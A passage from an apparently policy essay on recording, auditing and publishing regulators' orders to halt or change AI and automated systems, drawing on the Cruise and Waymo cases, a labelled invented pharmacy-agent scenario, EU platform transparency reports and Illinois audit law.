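For machines, it is still useful to record when each unit was updated. The last of the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault dated from 14 November, during the 13 days when Waymo was updating its fleet. The filing gives dates only for the whole fleet, so a reader cannot tell whether that car already had the fix. If it did, Waymo had an early sign that the fix was inadequate. An update server could record the time for each car automatically.

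Securities regulation already addresses computer systems that change. Under Rule 17a-4, a broker may have to reproduce a report on unusual activity in customers' accounts after changing the system that generated it. If the new system can produce the report only in a different format, the broker must explain each change that affected the report. If the new system cannot produce the report at all, the broker must supply the old system's settings. An AI company could similarly keep the settings and test results of each version, even if it no longer ran that version.

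Testing is the harder part. If the pharmacy company released a new version every working day and ran 299 test renewals on each, enough that a 1% error rate would probably show up, it would run about 75,000 a year. Software could run the tests easily, but a pharmacist who spent two minutes checking each result would need about 2,500 hours a year, more than a full-time job.

It seems better to run an automatic test on every version and have a pharmacist check a sample of the results, along with any that differ from the previous version's. The company might propose to test only the versions that change how the agent calculates doses, but this could miss faults caused by other changes. Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking school buses, and the fault appeared only when Waymo changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. An engineer could easily have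 considered that change unrelated to school buses.

Some AI systems also store memories of each customer's earlier conversations and adapt to them, so the same version may behave differently for two pharmacies. One entry per version would then not be detailed enough. The company would have to test the agent with several customers' stored memories and record which memories it used.

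## Who keeps, inspects and publishes the records

If only the pharmacy company kept a record of the regulator's orders, it could delete one without anyone noticing. If only the regulator kept it, the company would struggle to prove that it had answered on time.

### Three ways to divide custody

| Who holds the record | Misconduct it can expose | Misconduct it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The addressee alone | An authority that rewords an order afterwards or denies sending it | A company that deletes an order or moves its own compliance to an earlier time |
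| The authority alone | A company that denies receiving an order or claims that it said something else | An authority that backdates its reasons or discards a reply |
| Both, while a third party holds the fingerprints | Later changes by either side, and differences between the two copies | An event that both sides leave out, or an entry that was false from the start |

Leaving the record with the company that receives the order takes the least work, because the company already has the server logs. EU law will likewise require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. An authority that holds the only record has more control over it, but relies mostly on the company's reports to know how the order was carried out.

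It seems best for both sides to keep a copy. Each side records what it did and saw, and every evening sends the Merkle root of its log to a national archive. If someone later doubts an entry, a Merkle proof can show that it was in the log when the root was sent.

When each side keeps its own copy, the two will sometimes disagree, and someone has to work out why. A second copy also doesn't help when both sides want to leave out the same thing, such as a phone call in which an official asked for a favour. Only an outsider's record, such as a phone company's, could reveal that call.

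### What Cruise showed the regulator

California's suspension of Cruise in 2023 depended partly on what officials had seen on a screen. On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

The day after the crash, Cruise showed a video of it to California's DMV. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The department learned of the second movement from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October. IoT World Today's *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended in California* reported that Cruise maintained it had shared the full video.

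Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published its findings. The firm found that Cruise had played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging. In three of Cruise's meetings with officials, internet problems had probably kept them from seeing it clearly and in full. More than 100 employees, including some who briefed the officials, knew about the dragging by then, but nobody mentioned it because they planned to let the video "speak for itself".

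Both sides could therefore have been honest about the video. Cruise's computer may have played the file to the end while the DMV's screen froze. A shared record would have narrowed this dispute if Cruise had sent the file before the meeting and both sides had stored its fingerprint. The fingerprint would show that the DMV had the whole video, but not that anyone watched the last few seconds. To establish that, an official would have had to write down what the video showed and ask Cruise to confirm it. If the note had left out the second movement, Cruise would have had to correct it.

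A record of the meeting could not have settled what Cruise's staff intended. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. But in 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving a federal regulator, NHTSA, a false record to influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Although NHTSA received a copy of the full video on 3 October, Cruise's written report of the same day omitted the dragging, and the company did not correct it in a later report.

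The suspension order has a smaller gap, because Cruise could acknowledge receipt only on the form for requesting a hearing. A company that did not want a hearing would have had no form to sign. Cruise had five days from receipt to request one. The order took effect immediately on 24 October, and the DMV attached a certificate that an employee had mailed it. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says the department notified Cruise that day but does not give an hour.

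### A model record

The full record of the health regulator's order to halt renewals might look like this. The case and its dates are invented, and all times are in UTC.

| Field | Entry | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1-7Q4MX9 (the first order to this company, plus a random code) | Regulator |
| Order text | The signed order, its fingerprint and a timestamp token | Regulator |
| Authority and legal basis | The regulator's name, the signing official and the section of the statute | Regulator |
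| Addressee | The company's registered name and its address for official notices | Regulator |
| System | Renewal agent, version 4.2, with a fingerprint of its files and settings | Company |
| Action and deadline | Stop all renewals within one hour of receipt; the agent may still answer questions | Regulator |
| Reasons and incident | Doubled doses at eleven pharmacies; company incident 31 | Regulator |
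| Issue | 3 March 2026, 09:00 | Regulator |
| Receipt | 09:04:10 | Delivery service |
| Acknowledgement | 09:31, the duty manager repeats the order; 09:33, the official confirms it | Both |
| Evidence saved | 09:48, a copy of the agent's logs and settings | Company |
| Execution | 09:52:00, the engineer on call withdraws the agent's access | Company |
| Effect | 10:40:17, the last renewal, 36 minutes after the deadline | Pharmacies |
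| Verification | 14:15, 20 trial requests refused and 40 pharmacies' records checked; other pharmacies not checked | Inspector |
| Release | 12 March, 16:00, by order 4, after a corrected dosing table and 200 faultless test renewals | Delivery service |
| Corrections | 3 March, 12:50, time of effect changed from 10:00 to 10:40:17 because the pharmacies' logs had arrived | Company |
| Outside witnesses | A national archive and a timestamping service, which receive both logs' roots every evening | Both |

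Neither the company nor the regulator should be able to edit the other's entries. If the company thinks the regulator has recorded something wrongly, it can add an objection next to the entry. Inspectors can enter "not verified", but nobody should leave a field blank, because a reader could not tell whether the inspector never went or forgot to record the visit.

### Auditing the two copies

Suppose an auditor examines this company's orders a year later. The regulator confirms that it issued four. The auditor compares the two copies by serial number and finds all four orders in both.

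| Order | Acknowledgement in the regulator's copy | Acknowledgement in the company's copy | Command | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Halt renewals | 3 March, 09:31 | 3 March, 09:31 | 09:52:00 | 10:40:17 |
| 2. Warn patients | None | 3 March, 11:20 | 15:08:00 | 15:10:00 |
| 3. New dosing table | 5 March, 10:15 | 5 March, 10:15 | 14:30:00 | 14:26:00 |
| 4. Lift the halt | 12 March, 16:10 | 12 March, 16:10 | 16:25:00 | 16:27:00 |

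#### The missing acknowledgement

The company's copy contains a reply to order 2, but the regulator's does not. The company may have invented the reply later, or the regulator may have lost it.

The company sent the root of its log to the archive on the evening of 3 March. The auditor asks the company to prove that the entry was in the log with that root. If the proof fails, somebody added the entry afterwards, and the auditor should check everything else the company recorded that day. Here the proof succeeds, so the company had written the entry by that evening, but it might never have sent the reply.

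The company had answered in 18 minutes, but the delivery service's log shows that the reply went to the address of an official who had left the regulator. Nobody at the regulator had noticed that no reply had arrived or phoned to ask. The auditor adds a dated note of what happened, without filling in the regulator's missing entry, and asks which other companies still have the old address.

#### The effect before its command

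The company recorded that the new dosing table took effect four minutes before anyone gave the command to install it. It took the time of the command from its own server and the time of effect from a pharmacy's computer, which logged the agent's first answer with the corrected dose.

A wrong clock is the most likely explanation, but the auditor has to check by finding an event that both machines logged. Earlier that day, the pharmacy had sent the agent a question at 12:55:10 by its own clock, and the company's server logged it arriving at 13:00:00. Messages between the two normally take less than a second, so the pharmacy's clock was about 4 minutes and 50 seconds slow. The corrected time of effect is 14:30:50, which is 50 seconds after the command.

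If the clocks had agreed, the auditor would have had to look for an earlier change to the agent that nobody had logged under the order's number. The change might have been harmless, for example if an engineer had tried out the table before installing it officially. But it could also have altered something else, and no one would have tested for that. The auditor would want the version history and an interview with whoever was on duty.

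### Measuring how well orders work

A collection of such records can show whether companies and authorities are getting faster.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Time to acknowledge | From receipt to acknowledgement | Nobody is watching the order desk |
| Time to take effect | From receipt to effect | The company is slow to act, or work continues in queues and at resellers |
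| Verification rate | Verified orders as a share of all orders | The authority relies on companies' word |
| Time to release | From proof that the company has met the conditions to release | The authority is slow to lift restrictions |

The median is a sensible summary of acknowledgment times because one very slow reply does not distort it, but it depends on how missing replies are counted. The pharmacy company took 27, 15 and 10 minutes to acknowledge orders 1, 3 and 4. The regulator's copy has no reply to order 2. The median is 15 minutes if order 2 is left out, 21 minutes if it counts as the slowest, and 16.5 minutes if the auditor's figure of 18 minutes is used. A company could therefore improve its median by leaving out orders it never answered, so these should count as the slowest until someone finds the reply.

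Each kind of order should also have its own median. The median time to take effect across these four orders is about 172 minutes, but the halt took 96 minutes. Publishing the slowest time alongside the median would help too, since people often most need to know about the slowest halt.

#### What online platforms report

Online platforms in the EU already publish similar figures on the official orders they receive. Article 15 of the Digital Services Act, in the text adopted by the Council of the EU, requires a report at least once a year, though most small companies are exempt. The report must include the number of orders, sorted by country and type of illegal content, and the median times taken to acknowledge an order and to carry it out.

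Published figures can be incomplete or inconsistent. The French internet provider Free reported in its *Digital Services Act (DSA) Transparency report 2024* (2025) that its automated system could not count the orders to act against illegal content, only the 8,714 items they covered. It gave no acknowledgement time because it does not send authorities acknowledgements, which it says national law does not require. It gave its median time to give effect to orders as 36 "working hours" in the main text but 36 "hours" in the annex. With an eight-hour working day, 36 working hours is four and a half working days.

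*Counting without accountability* (2025), an analysis from the Berlin research institute HIIG, found other problems in seven larger platforms' reports for 2024. Most platforms stated how many orders they had received but not whether they had responded by deleting a post, blocking it in one country or doing something else. Facebook listed orders by country in one table and by type of content in another, so readers could not tell, for example, how many of Italy's orders concerned terrorism.

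The EU has since imposed a common template, and platforms published the first reports that used it in February 2026, according to the European Commission. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the reports of eight platforms with the EU's public database of moderation decisions. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. Platforms must send their decisions to the database "without undue delay", but the median delay was 30.9 days for X and 17.6 days for TikTok, while LinkedIn and Snapchat had almost no delay.

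The platforms made most of these decisions without an official order, so the delays are not evidence that X or TikTok obeyed authorities slowly. They do show that a common form alone will not produce reliable figures. For AI orders, the body that audits the two copies, not the companies, should calculate the medians.

#### Rehearsed orders

Statistics are of little use if a company receives one order in three years. An authority can get more data by sending practice orders. In the pharmacy case, the regulator might send an order at 3am on a Sunday, without warning, to halt a test copy of the agent that handles only invented patients. Both sides would record all seven moments as usual, and an inspector would then try to get a renewal through.

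The practice order should say "exercise" in its first line, and the company should confirm that word when it reads the order back. Otherwise an engineer might switch off the real service or, worse, treat a real order as practice. The practice order should also take the next number in the company's ordinary series, so that auditors don't find a gap they have to explain.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues' (2026) report on managing the risks of AI agents lists auditability and interruptibility as separate principles. A practice order tests both, since it checks whether an agent leaves usable evidence as well as whether it stops promptly, and an agent may stop promptly without leaving any. However, a test copy has no customers and probably no resellers, so it will usually stop faster than the real system. A practice order also doesn't show how a company behaves when obeying would cost it millions.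 The results of practice orders should be published separately from those of real orders.

### Retention periods and auditors

A record has to last longer than any dispute about it. An order to change a system may matter for as long as anyone uses the system, so a fixed period from the date of the order would sometimes be too short. Illinois has a better rule for its AI audit reports, which developers must keep for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. Both parties should keep an order's record until five years after deployment ends or six years after release, whichever is later.

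#### The Illinois audits

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, will require large developers of frontier models to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. A developer that qualifies as large after that date has 90 days to hire one. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the audit's result.

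The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. These limits protect secrets, though an auditor cannot easily compare a log with the regulator's without taking a copy away.

The audit report must say whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

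The audit would not normally cover intervention orders. It concerns only the section of the law on the developer's safety framework, which is its published plan for managing catastrophic risks, and even the duty to report incidents is in a different section. The framework must describe how the developer responds to critical safety incidents. If a developer promised there to acknowledge official orders within 15 minutes, the auditor could check whether it did. Illinois could add the handling of orders to the list of what every framework must contain.

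#### Who should choose the auditor

Under the Illinois law, the developer picks the auditor. An auditor that hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient, even if its fee does not depend on the result. Outsiders might be wary of such audits, as the Cruise case shows. Quinn Emanuel's report harshly criticised Cruise's leaders and may have been right about their intentions, but sceptics could point out that Cruise had paid for it.

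For intervention orders, it would be better if a body outside both parties, such as a national audit office, assigned the auditor and changed the firm every few years. The companies could still pay through a common levy. The outside body should also have the power to inspect the authority's records, since the more serious fault in the pharmacy audit was the regulator's failure to read a reply. A company's auditor has no right to inspect those records.

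### A public register of orders

An auditor's findings may reach only a few officials, whereas a public register would list every intervention order for anyone to read.

1. An order to halt or restrict an AI system affects people who were never told about it in advance, including customers and competitors.
2. They can't challenge the order, or plan for the next one, without knowing what it said and why.
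3. Favouritism and overreach show up only when people can compare how an authority treats different companies.
4. Neither the authority nor the company can be relied on to publish a fair account by itself.
5. Delay and redaction can reduce the harm of publication until it is smaller than the benefit.
6. Authorities should therefore publish their orders in a register.

The Commerce Department's unpublished letter of June 2026 is good evidence for the first four premises. Just Security noted that the secrecy led some people to speculate that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply chain risk in February. A register would have shown whether other companies had received similar orders, though it would not have disproved the speculation. The main objections are to the fifth premise, which is the doubtful one.

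#### National security

The risk of teaching attackers about an unfixed weakness justifies delaying publication of the reasons for an order, but it rarely justifies hiding the order itself. Users of Fable 5 could see within hours that the model was gone. The case for hiding an order is stronger when only a company's own staff or a few partners use the model, because revealing that the order exists might show what the government knows.

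The FBI's national security letters are one precedent for partial secrecy. The FBI uses them to demand customer records from phone and internet companies without a judge's approval, and usually forbids the companies to mention them. Since 2015, US law has let companies publish the number of letters they receive in bands of 100 to 1,000, starting at zero. The width of the bands depends on how much else the company discloses.

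Reporting in bands works for companies that receive hundreds of demands. It would be almost useless for AI orders, because a company forced to shut down its best model would report "0 to 99", and so would a company that had received no order. Narrower bands would help only if they separated zero from one, which would reveal what the authority wanted to hide.

Delayed publication seems better. The authority could publish the order's date, addressee, required action and a fingerprint of its text at once, and its reasons within 90 days. A judge would have to approve any longer delay or a decision to hide the whole order. When the text was published, anyone could check it against the fingerprint. Auditors would have the orders' serial numbers, but the register should leave them out because a list that ran 1, 2, 4 would reveal a secret third order.

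#### Trade secrets

An order may describe how a company's safeguards work or which customers use a model. The authority can black out these details, but companies may ask it to black out far more than necessary. SB 315 requires developers that redact the documents they publish to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and to keep the originals for five years. If the same rule applied to a register, readers would at least know whether a missing paragraph concerned a security flaw or a customer list.

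#### Market effects

News of an order can lower a company's share price and drive away customers, even if the authority withdraws the order a week later. The register should therefore show the release as prominently as the order. But if an order stays hidden for 90 days, officials, employees and favoured customers who know about it could trade on the information. This is another argument for publishing the order immediately and withholding only the reasons for it. California's DMV announced Cruise's suspension on the day it issued the order.

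#### Informal requests

A register may also encourage officials to avoid giving orders. An official who does not want to explain a decision in public can phone the company and ask for a favour, and a company that fears the publicity may be glad to agree. The register should therefore also list voluntary requests, such as the one OpenAI received about GPT-5.6, labelled separately. Officials could still leave phone requests off the register, but a company that kept a note of the call could prove the request was made.
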